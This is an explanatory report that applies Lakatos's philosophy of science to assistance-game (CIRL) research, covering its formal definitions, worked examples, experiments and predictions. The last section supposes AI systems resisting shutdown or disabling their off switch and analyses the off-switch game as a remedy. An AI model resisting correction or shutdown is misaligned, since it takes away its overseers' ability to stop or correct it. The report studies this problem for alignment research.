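# Has assistance-game research progressed or degenerated? A Lakatosian appraisal, 2016 to 2025

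## What would it mean for this research to progress or degenerate?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant who share a goal that only the person knows at the start. The assistant has to infer the goal from what the person does, while being useful in the meantime. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the model in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). They offered it as an alternative to the usual arrangement, in which a designer writes down an objective and the machine pursues it even if it is wrong.

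For example, a woman in a kitchen wants to make either soup or salad, and a robot can chop, fetch, wait or ask. Both receive the same score, which depends on whether she gets the meal she wanted. When she takes out a stockpot, the robot learns something about what will score well. She may also take the pot out earlier than she needs it, as a hint, and a robot that allows for this can learn faster. Each player's best move depends on what the other is likely to do, which is why the model is a game.

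Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function defines what counts as doing well by assigning a number to each situation or action. The reward parameters, written θ, are the part of the reward function that only the human knows (in the kitchen example, whether the human wants soup or salad). A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has seen so far to its next action. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. Reward learning means first learning a reward function from human feedback and then optimising it as a separate step. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a form of reward learning that developers widely use to train language models. A partially observable Markov decision process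 (POMDP) is a model of one agent acting over time without seeing the full state of its world.

Since 2016 researchers have extended the assistance game to people who make mistakes, to players who each hold information the other lacks, to several principals (the people an assistant acts for) and to principals whose interests conflict. They have also argued for it over reward learning, and in 2025 one group solved a version of it at scale in the video game Minecraft. But a formalism this flexible is easy to extend. If a critic objects that people are irrational, for example, a researcher can add a model of irrationality. An extension therefore counts as progress only if it predicted something new that turned out to be true, rather than just repairing the problem that prompted it.

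### Lakatos's account

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) made this distinction central to his theory of scientific progress in a long essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's conference proceedings, *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). He was arguing with Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must risk being contradicted by observation and that scientists should drop it if it is. Lakatos replied that the best scientists often keep such theories. Astronomers accepted that Mercury's orbit disagreed with Newton's mechanics, but for eighty-five years no one counted this as a refutation. Lakatos thought they had behaved sensibly. If he was right, keeping a theory despite contrary observations is not enough to make research bad science.

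His remedy was to stop judging theories one at a time. He judged research programmes instead, each of them a series of theories with a common hard core, meaning claims that the programme's members have decided not to give up. Around the core lies a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) lays out the logic. Write H for the hard core, A for the auxiliary assumptions and O for something that an observer should see:

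- If H and A are both true, then O.
- O turns out to be false.
- So H and A are not both true.

Logic alone doesn't determine whether to blame H or A. Members of a programme keep H as a matter of policy and revise A. For Newtonians, H was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation, which by themselves imply nothing about what anyone will see in the night sky. A was everything else needed to predict an observation, including the number, positions and masses of the planets and how the atmosphere bends light.

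A good programme also has a plan for changing its protective belt, which Lakatos called the positive heuristic. Newton began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed point-like sun. That model contradicted his own third law, so he let both bodies revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, turned the points into balls, set the balls spinning and let the planets pull on one another. He made hardly any of these changes in response to an observation. He knew that the early models were false and roughly what would replace them. Early models of assistance games similarly assume a more or less flawless human, and critics who point out that real people are not like that are telling the modellers something they already know. Dropping the assumption as planned is not a sign of trouble, but it is not yet progress either.

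Lakatos set a further condition for progress. He considered a series of theories, each of which keeps what its predecessor got right and changes some auxiliary assumption to deal with an anomaly, and he called the move from one theory to the next a problem shift. A shift is theoretically progressive if the later theory predicts a novel fact, meaning one that the earlier theory made improbable or ruled out. It is empirically progressive if at least some of these predictions come true. A shift that is both is progressive, and any other is degenerating. We can check immediately by logic whether a theory adds content, but confirmation may take indefinitely long. Lakatos expected every step to add content but required confirmation only now and then. He did not count repetition as progress, such as finding that swan B is white when we already know that swan A is. Similarly, showing that a method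 works in a second small simulated world much like the first is not progress.

Lakatos counted three ways for a repair to be ad hoc:

- It adds no new content. The theory fits the awkward fact and predicts nothing else.
- It adds new content, and none of it survives testing. His example was the theory of radiation that Bohr, Kramers and Slater proposed in 1924, which failed in every one of its new predictions.
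- It adds new content, some of which observation confirms, but the addition has nothing to do with the programme's own plan.

The last item does not count as progress, even though a prediction is confirmed, because anyone can make a theory predict more by adding an unrelated truth to it. Lakatos wanted the new assumption to come from the programme's heuristic. Researchers in an engineering field are constantly tempted to add unrelated improvements. A group may improve its system by adding a technique that has been working well across machine learning, but the improvement is then evidence for the technique rather than for the programme.

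### A repair that paid and one that did not

*Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025), which applies Lakatos's criteria to a dispute in quantum physics, calls the explanation of Uranus's orbit a textbook case of progress. Uranus had strayed from the path that Newtonian calculation gave it. Astronomers kept Newton's laws and changed an assumption in the protective belt, the number of planets. The change would have been ad hoc if it had only removed the discrepancy, but it also let astronomers calculate where the unseen planet should be. In 1846 observers in Berlin looked there and found Neptune within about a degree of the predicted position.

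Astronomers first proposed Neptune to repair a theory, and this doesn't count against the proposal. A repair should be judged by whether it also exposes the theory to a new way of being wrong. Astronomers later tried the same kind of repair for Mercury, postulating a planet inside its orbit, but nobody ever found one.

The late years of Niels Bohr's model of the atom are a more useful example of degeneration than any crank theory, because the programme had been a triumph, progressing rapidly from 1913. By the early 1920s, Bohr's followers were making one repair after another. The theory implied that two-atom molecules give off light at frequencies proportional to (m + 1)² − m², with m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, which puts successive lines in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5. Measurements contradicted this. Bohr's followers replaced m² with m(m + 1) throughout the formula, which changes the ratio to 1 : 2 :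 3 and fits the data. Nothing in the theory called for the substitution, and according to Lakatos it achieved nothing except the fit. A rival programme, wave mechanics, appeared in 1924. It led to the discovery of a new fact, the diffraction of electrons, and explained the changes that Bohr's followers had made only to fit the data.

The patched formula was correct, so a degenerating shift can still have true content. Showing that assistance-game research has degenerated would therefore not settle whether assistants ought to be uncertain about what people want.

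### New in time, or new to the theory?

Whether research counts as progressing depends largely on what "novel" means. Lakatos at first considered a fact novel, roughly, if nobody knew it before the theory predicted it. By that definition, general relativity earns no credit for explaining the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had known about it for more than half a century. Yet most people regard that explanation as one of the theory's great successes.

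Elie Zahar, who wrote a paper on Copernicus with Lakatos, proposed a change to the definition of a novel prediction, which Lakatos accepted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prediction is novel under this definition if no rival programme makes it and either nobody knew the fact beforehand or the programme's hard core was not devised to explain it. Einstein's result about Mercury meets the last condition, because he had been working on other problems and the result followed from his equations. John Worrall, who co-edited Lakatos's papers, focused on how the theory was constructed. In his view, a fact that the theorist used to build the theory, for instance to set the value of an adjustable parameter, cannot also support it.

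The construction test is the right one for assistance games, and it is demanding because researchers design formal models to produce certain behaviour. If a designer chooses the rules of a game so that the assistant will ask questions, and the assistant then asks questions, the result shows only that the designer did the maths correctly. The same applies to the human model, which is the assistant's assumption about how a person with given goals will act. Such models often contain a number for how reliably people choose the better option. If researchers fit that number to a group's choices, a match with those same choices shows only that the model is flexible enough to fit them. The model would pass the test if it went on to predict what the same people do in a different task.

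Redescribing a known result can count as progress, but only for a programme that has already had other predictions confirmed. Lakatos wrote that an old fact under a new interpretation should count as a new fact. Read loosely, this would let anyone redescribe RLHF as a special case of an assistance game and claim all of its successes. But some thirty pages earlier in the same essay, he had dismissed the Cartesians' attempts to re-explain Newtonian gravity in terms of their own clockwork as a "mere linguistic exercise", because the translation predicted nothing. The two passages are consistent because the reinterpretation he credited as a discovery, Bohr's account of known spectral lines, came from a programme that had already proved itself by a long run of other predictions.

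### Theorems, simulations, people and products

Lakatos's examples are mostly about planets and atoms. Papers on assistance games contain definitions, theorems, algorithms, simulations and some experiments on people. The papers tend to introduce all of these with "we show", although these kinds of result differ greatly in what they could confirm.

Take the claim that an assistant which is unsure of the goal will sometimes ask before it acts. In the kitchen, let the robot believe with probability p, at least one half, that the woman wants soup. Starting the right dish scores 1, starting the wrong one scores −L, and asking costs c but settles the question. If the robot guesses soup, the expected score is p − (1 − p)L. If it asks, the score is 1 − c. Asking is better when

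(1 − p)(1 + L) > c,

in other words when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by what the mistake would cost compared with getting it right, exceeds the price of the interruption.

This is a small and unsurprising theorem. Any textbook treatment of decisions under uncertainty gives the same inequality, so it does not favour assistance games over a rival. A theorem would be unexpected if the definitions were not chosen to produce it and informed people would have bet against it. Even an unexpected theorem would not be empirical in Lakatos's sense, because a proof shows what follows from the assumptions but not whether they are true of anyone. A proof can establish theoretical progress if what follows includes something observable. Lakatos also gave programmes separate credit for stimulating mathematics, and he thought the calculus that Newtonians developed was part of their programme's greatness.

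Solving a game means computing policies for it, and a computed policy may include behaviour that nobody wrote in. For example, a robot with no explicit reward for caution might start by washing the vegetables that both dishes need and watch what the woman reaches for next. Such results are persuasive, but the simulated woman is also a program the researchers wrote, so the demonstration concerns two pieces of software. Lakatos would probably have classed it with the theorems, as a consequence of the assumptions that was too long to work out by hand. Large games are a partial exception, because they can't be solved exactly and researchers train approximate policies with learning algorithms that may or may not find good ones. Whether training succeeds is an empirical fact, but it is a fact about algorithms and bears only indirectly on whether the model describes people.

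A finding from a study with real people is fully empirical, and it tests the human model, which is a large part of the protective belt. Its value depends on how precise the prediction was. Lakatos drew on a warning from the psychologist Paul Meehl that better measurement makes a theory's test harder to pass in physics but commonly makes it easier in psychology. This is because psychological theories often predict only that one group will differ from another, and with enough data almost any two groups do. "People will do better with our assistant than with the baseline" is a prediction of this sort. Predicting which mistakes people would make, or in which tasks the assistance-game design would do worse than the baseline, would make a study much more valuable.

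The remaining kind of result concerns systems in ordinary use, which is closest to the programme's purpose. Researchers may predict that products built as assistance games will avoid a particular failure, but nobody can test this until somebody builds them. Or they may predict that products trained in another way, such as by RLHF, will show a failure that follows from assistance-game theory and not from other accounts. This second kind of prediction can be tested today. Researchers have to write it down before the failure becomes common knowledge, and they have to derive it from the theory, not just from a general suspicion that optimising the wrong target ends badly.

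By Lakatos's definitions, only work with people and deployed systems can make this programme empirically progressive in the sense that matters to its aims. If it kept producing only theorems and experiments with simulated humans, it would count as degenerating, however surprising the theorems were, because Lakatos required confirmation as well as content. This standard is harsh on young programmes, and he softened it. He wrote that a programme may need decades of theoretical work to reach its first novel facts, and that a new one deserves shelter from a powerful established rival as long as it would count as progressive if the rival didn't exist. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) uses a third term in its title, alongside Lakatos's "progressive" and "degenerating". "Stagnant" might suit a programme that is neither patching failures nor confirming predictions.

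### Feyerabend's objection: how long may a programme wait?

Paul Feyerabend attacked Lakatos's scheme in the same Lakatos and Musgrave volume. He argued that what looks like degeneration may be the start of a long recovery, so the standard forbids nothing unless it comes with a time limit. Any limit is arbitrary, though, since a scientist who may wait ten years can fairly ask for an eleventh.

History supports this objection. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, applied the method to research on intelligence testing. He concluded that the programme which explained group differences by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence of large rises in test scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead. Lakatos's own defence was to separate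 appraisal from advice. He held that philosophers judge how well programmes are doing, and scientists may work on whichever they like provided they admit how it is doing. *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation* (2009) suggests that his rule about replacing degenerating programmes with progressive ones may even be meant for historians. Feyerabend replied to Lakatos that police who may describe crimes but never arrest anyone are not police. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no worked-out answer in Lakatos's surviving letters and treats the problem as still open.

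Dating the verdict avoids most of the difficulty. "Up to December 2026 the programme had, or had not, made novel predictions that held up" is a claim about the past that evidence can settle. Later events can't make it false, although they may make it a poor guide to the programme's worth. Urbach's mistake was less in the scoring than in what readers were likely to infer from the score. A dated verdict should also come with a list of the results that would reverse it. As Feyerabend would be quick to point out, nobody is bound by such a verdict. But a doctoral student choosing a topic, or a foundation choosing among grant applications, can still take the track record into account. Lakatos did not think a poor record was sufficient reason to abandon a programme. He thought there also had to be a rival that explained the programme's successes and went on to predict more.

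How long to wait for a research programme to progress is a matter of judgement. William Prout proposed in 1815 that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen, and about a century passed before physicists vindicated him. Assistance-game research has had only ten years. But Prout's defenders had to reform analytical chemistry before they could test his hypothesis properly, whereas a laboratory can study how people behave with an assistant by recruiting participants.

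### Can a design framework predict anything?

The other, more basic objection is that Lakatos's test is the wrong one for assistance games, because an assistance game is a proposal about how to build something. People judge a suspension bridge by whether it stands up, not by whether it predicts novel facts.

A design proposal does make conditional predictions, which partly answers the objection. It implies that a system built one way will do certain things that a system built another way will not, and such claims can fail. The objection still has some force because so much of this work is mathematics, and two further criteria are useful for the mathematical part.

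Lakatos's earlier work "Proofs and Refutations", published in 1963–64, provides one example. It is a classroom dialogue about the formula V − E + F = 2, which relates the numbers of corners (V), edges (E) and faces (F) of a solid with flat faces. The teacher offers a proof, and a student produces a counterexample, a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle, for which V − E + F is 4. The class could declare that the hollowed cube is not a true polyhedron. It could restrict the theorem to "normal" solids, which is safe, but each restriction removes content, until the theorem says only that the formula holds for the solids for which it holds. Or it could search the proof for the hidden assumption that the counterexample violates and use it to state a deeper result. Mathematicians eventually did this and found that, for a solid with g tunnels through it and no ring-shaped faces, V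 − E + F = 2 − 2g. This result includes the old theorem as the case g = 0 and also covers solids with tunnels, which had been exceptions.

That gives a way to tell growth from retreat where there are no observations. Suppose a theorem about assistants holds for a flawless human, and somebody describes a flawed one for whom it fails. It is a retreat if researchers respond by limiting the theorem to flawless humans, and growth if they identify which flaws matter and prove something about all humans without those flaws.

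Lakatos also described how a programme that makes no empirical predictions can degenerate. Rudolf Carnap had set out to show how evidence can partly confirm scientific theories. This required him to solve sub-problems, which led to further sub-problems, and the work ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Carnap solved many of these problems, but Lakatos complained that the programme had created them and that they were less interesting than the one it began with.

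The other standard comes from the philosopher Larry Laudan, who proposed in the 1970s that science progresses by solving problems. He appraises a research tradition by adding up the problems it has solved, weighted by importance, and subtracting the anomalies and conceptual difficulties it has produced. Novelty doesn't matter, so a theory that resolves a long-standing difficulty gets full credit even if everyone saw the difficulty coming. Laudan's standard therefore rewards honest repairs that Lakatos's does not. Its weakness is that there is no agreed way to count or weigh problems, so enthusiasts will overcount the ones their tradition has solved.

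Carnap's case suggests crediting a programme for solving a problem only if somebody outside the programme wanted it solved. A faster algorithm for solving assistance games removes an obstacle that the programme itself introduced, so it earns credit only when the solved game does something people already wanted.

Some alignment researchers apply a more generous standard than either. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), Adam Shimi writes that he would not bet on any current proposal for aligning AI, but that the field is still making progress because wrong ideas generate tools, discussion and better questions. He reviews seven research agendas and finds something to value in each, though he doubts them all. This is a sensible reason to keep many lines of work going, and Lakatos also wanted programmes to compete. But the standard is too easy to meet to be a good test of progress,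 since it is hard to think of a serious research effort that would fail it.

### Precedents

Philosophers and scientists have applied Lakatos's criteria well beyond his own examples. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) is probably the closest precedent for this report, since it appraises a programme of computational modelling, the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain. It describes a degenerating programme as one that produces little new theory and repeatedly confirms very similar ideas, a description that suits machine learning fairly well. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) is closer in subject. It surveys game-theoretic work on alignment and notes where formal guarantees are still thin, but it groups the work by topic (whose preferences count, which side's alignment takes priority, how values change over time) rather than by whether predictions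 came true.

The preprint server arXiv appears to hold no Lakatosian appraisal of assistance games, though one may exist elsewhere. Readers also can't simply take the hard core from the founding paper, since Lakatos granted that a core forms slowly, by trial and error. The division into core, belt and heuristic is therefore this reference's own reconstruction, and people who work on assistance games may well divide the programme differently.

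## What did the 2016 theory assert, and what did it predict?

The assistance game grew out of dissatisfaction with inverse reinforcement learning. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) objected to the simple plan in which a robot watches a person, infers her reward function and then adopts it. If the plan is taken literally, a robot that learns she wants coffee every morning will end up wanting coffee itself. Defining the robot's reward as her getting coffee easily fixes this. Their deeper objection was that the plan assumes she behaves as though nobody were watching. Someone who wants a robot to learn about coffee would explain the steps, show it where the spare supplies are and let it try. This is an inefficient way to make coffee, so a robot that assumes she is acting efficiently will misread her behavior.

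### The definition

A CIRL game between a human, H, and a robot, R, has the following components, with the kitchen as the example:

- S, the set of world states (what is chopped, what is on the stove).
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot, which may differ.
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability that the next state is s′, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters (soup or salad). The true value θ stays the same throughout the game, and only the human observes it.
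- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward that both players receive.
- P₀(s₀, θ), a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

The game starts with a random draw of s₀ and θ from P₀. At each step both players observe the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and see what the other did. The robot's policy can depend only on past states and actions, so it never sees the rewards it collects. Otherwise it could find out what she wants by trial and error. The value of a pair of policies is the expected sum of discounted rewards,

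E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ^H, aₜ^R; θ) ],

and an optimal pair is the best that the two could do if they agreed on a plan before the human learned θ.

The reward has no term for the human's teaching or the robot's learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a key property of the model. Because the two players share a reward, the human has a reason to teach, and the robot to learn, whenever doing so would increase it.

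### Reducing two players to one

Games in which players hold different information are usually very hard to solve, even when the players are on the same side. Each player has to track what the other might know, including what the other thinks that player knows. The general problem is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time.

CIRL games are easier to solve than the general two-player cooperative problem because the only private information is the human's reward parameter θ, which never changes. The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a table that lists an action for each θ, such as "if you want soup, take out the stockpot; if you want salad, wash the lettuce". The human then takes the action listed for the dish she wants. Any pair of policies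 for the two players corresponds to some policy for the coordinator, who is a single agent facing a POMDP. The hidden state of that POMDP is the pair (s, θ), which has |S|·|Θ| possible values, or 10,000 for a kitchen with 1,000 states and 10 possible dishes. In the general problem, the hidden state would also have to include each player's history.

The coordinator knows exactly as much about θ as the robot does. In any POMDP the best action depends only on the current belief about the hidden state, so there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot considers only the current state and its belief b about θ. It doesn't matter how the robot came to hold that belief. When the human acts, the robot updates by Bayes' rule:

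b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π^H(a^H | s, b, θ).

The last factor is the human's policy, so the same action can be strong evidence under one policy and no evidence under another. The theorem covers only optimal pairs of policies. If a person's behaviour depends on the history in some other way, the robot may need to remember more than its belief.

Two difficulties remain, the first of which is computational. The coordinator chooses among |A^R|·|A^H|^|Θ| combinations of robot action and human table. With four actions each, there are 64 combinations for two recipes and over four million for ten. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), presents a way to remove the exponential factor. Since the human knows θ, an algorithm can compute her best reply directly instead of searching through tables. In a cooking game with two ingredients and three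 recipes, this cut the solution time from 394.5 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory.

The other difficulty is that there is no coordinator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can program the human half of an optimal pair. They distinguished computing such a pair from solving the game in practice, and deferred the question of how two independent players would coordinate.

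### Paperclips and staples

The 2016 paper's worked example has two rounds. The human first makes two items: two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is drawn uniformly from [0, 1].

Suppose she does what would be best if the robot weren't there, which the 2016 paper calls demonstration by expert. She makes two of whichever item she prefers. If she makes two staples, the robot infers that θ is below ½, with an average of ¼. Making only staples then has an expected value of 90 × ¾ = 67.5, compared with 50 for making some of each, so the robot makes 90 staples. Together they make 92 of her preferred item, worth 92 · max(θ, 1 − θ). The average of max(θ, 1 − θ) is ¾, so the expected total is 69.

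This serves her badly if she is nearly indifferent, because she would then rather have the robot make 50 of each. If she anticipates how the robot will respond, she is really choosing between 92 staples, 92 paperclips and 51 of each. The last option is worth 51 whatever θ is. It is best when

51 ≥ 92θ and 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), that is, 41/92 ≤ θ ≤ 51/92,

or roughly between 0.446 and 0.554. At θ = 0.45, for instance, making one of each costs her 0.1 in her own round and gains her 0.5 in the robot's. The robot's replies are still the best available to it, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. This was enough to prove the theorem that they wanted: demonstrating like an expert is not, in general, the human's best response to a robot that assumes expert demonstrations.

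However, teaching raises the expected total only from 69 to about 69.27, or by 0.4%. The gain is 5 at θ = ½ and falls linearly to zero at each threshold, forming two triangles of height 5 and base 5/92, with a combined area of 25/92. If the robot ignored her choice, the total would be 51.5, so nearly all the benefit comes from ordinary inference. Teaching could hardly have added more here, since a robot that knew θ from the start would only bring the total to 69.28.

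The gain can be much larger in other games. In the cooking game from Hadfield-Menell's thesis, a sandwich and a tomato soup share ingredients, so watching an expert often leaves the robot unsure which she wants. In the optimal solution, the human reaches for tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. The robot then prepares the right dish every time, whereas the version based on inverse reinforcement learning fails up to half the time. Waiting as a signal is a good example of behaviour that nobody specified. But the modeller chooses the game, so neither 0.4% nor 50% is an estimate of how much teaching helps in general.

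The small example also illustrates the coordination problem, because it has more than one equilibrium. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019), a book for general readers by one of the 2016 authors, presents the same game but wrongly states that it has only one. Suppose that the robot treats two paperclips as a request for staples, and two staples as a request for paperclips. A human who wants staples then does best to make two paperclips, and the robot is right to interpret them as it does. This reversed code yields about 68.28, which is worse than not teaching, yet neither player can improve on it alone. If the two players use different codes, a human who cares only about staples gets 2 staples and 90 worthless paperclips. Hadfield-Menell later proved that some CIRL games have several equilibria with different values.

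### The gridworld experiment

The 2016 experiment tested teaching in a larger game. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game while the robot observed. The robot then restarted from a random square and acted alone. The reward in each square depended on its distance from 3 or 10 landmarks, and θ specified how good or bad each landmark was. The robot used a standard algorithm, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes a noisy expert.

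The expert human took the path with the most reward. The instructive human chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) adds up the landmark features along the path, φ_θ is the total that the robot would expect from someone with parameters θ, and η is the weight on communicating. In one illustrated case with two areas of high reward, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there. The instructive human visited both, so the robot learned about both.

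Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran both policies on the same 500 random values of θ for each number of landmarks. Their main measure was regret, the reward lost because the robot optimised its estimate of θ instead of the true value. Average regret fell from 11.3 to 0.2 with three landmarks and from 16.1 to 4.3 with ten. With ten landmarks, the robot behaved much better even though its overall estimate of what the human valued hardly improved (the error fell from 15.3 to 13.3).

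The differences were highly significant, with F statistics above 962, but this means little in a simulation, where researchers can make the sample as large as they like. The simulated human also knew which algorithm the robot was running. The result is good evidence that the approximate teaching rule works when the robot runs that algorithm, but it provides no evidence about people.

A follow-up simulation varied λ, which sets how close to optimal the robot expects the human to be. Regret was lowest at intermediate values, so a human who teaches well is better off with a robot that expects some mistakes. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. One that expects perfection also learns little, because many values of θ have the same best path and a demonstration of that path can't show which value is the human's.

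### What Fern and colleagues already had

Much of this predates 2016. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues described an assistant that shares a user's objective but can't see her goal, so it infers the goal from her actions and picks the most helpful action under uncertainty. They modelled the assistant's problem as a POMDP and proved that it is PSPACE-complete (very probably intractable in the worst case) even if the world behaves deterministically.

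They also tested their assistants on people. Twelve computer science graduate students fetched items on a grid with doors between the cells, while an assistant tried to open the right door in advance. The assistant saved 51–55% of the actions that an efficient user working alone would need, compared with 25% for opening doors at random and 78% for an assistant that knew the goal. In a kitchen game with eight recipes, the saving was 54–64%.

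The 2014 model by Fern and colleagues differs from CIRL most importantly in how it treats the human. It makes her policy part of the environment, as a fixed rule giving the probability of each action in each state for each goal. Fern and colleagues wrote that their model assumes a user who is oblivious to the assistant, and that it would be interesting to relax this assumption if the problem stayed tractable. CIRL relaxes it by making her a player, which the 2016 paper calls crucial to modelling her incentive to teach. A modeller could insert a teaching policy into the 2014 model, but would have to know beforehand how people teach, and the policy would not change when the assistant did. In CIRL, the teaching policy is derived from the model, so if a designer replaces the robot's algorithm, the theory implies a specific change in how the human should act.

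By Lakatos's criteria, that shift is theoretically progressive because CIRL has consequences that the earlier model lacks. It was not yet empirically progressive. The 2014 paper included user studies and the 2016 paper had none, so the newer theory began with less confirmation. The user studies gave slight, mixed evidence about the disputed assumption, since some of the students kept to a fixed route whatever the assistant did, while others were more flexible.

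### Core, belt and heuristic

Four claims recur in the founders' writings and make a plausible hard core:

- The machine's only objective is the human's payoff.
- The machine is uncertain what that payoff is.
- What people do is its main evidence.
- The human is a player, who may adapt her behaviour to the machine.

The first three claims are close to the principles for beneficial machines in Russell's book. The fourth comes from the 2016 paper and from Hadfield-Menell's thesis, where it is part of the last of the three propositions he defends. The thesis also proposes that systems should respond to uncertainty about the principal's goal, which matches the second claim.

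Russell calls the assistance game in his book a "first version of the theory". In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as the simplest base case of an assistance game. The founders' stated plan, or positive heuristic, was to start there, drop the unrealistic assumptions one by one, solve each new game and see whether helpful behaviour emerges without anyone scripting it. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists several such extensions, including irrational humans, humans who don't know their own preferences, and several humans or robots at once.

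The assumptions due for replacement form the protective belt. The founders had already identified most of the weak points:

| Assumption in the 2016 game | What the founders said about it |
|---|---|
| The human knows θ | Hadfield-Menell told Filan that this seems "perhaps fishy" and cited later work in which she learns θ by experience |
| θ never changes | Russell noted that preferences change between birth and adulthood, but kept the idealisation for the time being |
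| The human acts rationally | Russell wrote that machines must allow for the imperfections that come between preferences and choices |
| There is one human | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested an extension to groups with competing objectives |
| Both players see the whole state | Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the real problem is full of partial information |
| The robot's prior includes the true θ | Russell warned that a robot certain a paperclip is worth 25–75 cents will settle on 25 if the truth is 12 |
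| The players can coordinate | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this to future work |

### Where the reconstruction is open to dispute

The fourth claim's place in the core is the most doubtful. Russell's three principles don't mention it, and the 2014 assistant satisfies all of them. If the claim belongs in the belt, the programme is older than 2016, CIRL is one of its problem shifts rather than its beginning, and the experiments with the twelve students count in the programme's favour. One reason to keep the claim in the core is that researchers have done so. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still defines solving an assistance game as finding a strategy for the team. The robot's belief updates in such games depend on the human's entire policy, which the paper treats as a distinctive feature. Another reason is that the fourth claim yields the riskiest predictions.

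The founders also differ on what kind of thing an assistance game is. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that it is primarily an analytical tool. He said that building current systems as solutions to assistance games would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk, partly because methods for tracking uncertainty weren't good enough. He also said that equilibria in CIRL should be thought about carefully. Russell is more ambitious and expects the approach to lead eventually to machines that pose no threat, however intelligent they are. An analytical tool is much harder to refute than a claim that a design will lead to safe machines, so evidence that real people don't play equilibria counts more against Russell's version than Hadfield-Menell's.

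Russell's own candidate for the part that should never be given up is the link between deferential behaviour and uncertainty about preferences, a "core idea" he is confident will survive every elaboration. In the reconstruction above, that link follows from the core together with assumptions about the human. If the link failed for some realistic kind of person, Russell would lose his core idea, but under this reconstruction researchers could respond by revising the belt.

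### The predictions on record

Later work can be judged against at least six predictions from the founding texts. Some are explicit, and others need a short derivation.

1. Experienced users will teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues told designers to expect demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly instead of ones that earn the most reward. That people sometimes teach was not news in 2016. The risky part is when they do it. In the paperclip game, only people close to indifference should depart from what they would do alone, so it would count against the theory if experienced players with strong preferences departed just as often.
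2. An assistant that treats people as teachers will serve them better than one that treats them as oblivious experts. The comparison has to involve real people, since simulated humans who play their half of an optimal pair guarantee the result.
3. People who are trying to teach will do better with an assistant that expects a moderate amount of error than with one that expects perfection. So far this rested on a simulation.
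4. Pairs will develop private codes. If a game has several equilibria, a person and an assistant who adapt to each other should settle on one, and their performance should drop when they swap partners with another pair.
5. Machines that are uncertain about the goal will ask, defer and accept correction, and will do so less as they become more confident or as the human becomes less reliable (the off-switch game makes this precise). Since any uncertain agent will sometimes ask, the test is whether systems built this way keep deferring when it matters.
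6. Systems that optimise a fixed but incomplete objective will do more harm as they become more capable. Hadfield-Menell and Russell both argue this, but so does almost everyone who has written about badly chosen targets, including the economists whom Hadfield-Menell cites.

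## How did the programme answer the objection that its assistants may resist correction?

A system with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal while off. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried to make a system corrigible by adjusting its utility function, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, the first extension of CIRL, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to derive corrigibility from the machine's uncertainty about what people want.

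### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action that is worth u to a human. She knows u, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

- Act without consulting her, for instance by disabling the switch. Both players get u.
- Switch itself off. Both get 0.
- Propose the action and wait. Both get u if she allows it and 0 if she switches the robot off.

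A rational human allows the action when u is at least 0, so waiting yields max(u, 0). Whatever u turns out to be, max(u, 0) is at least as large as u and at least as large as 0. The same must therefore hold on average:

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of u.

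In Russell's book *Human Compatible*, an assistant must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. It treats the booking's value to her, u, as equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from the bad bookings she prevents.

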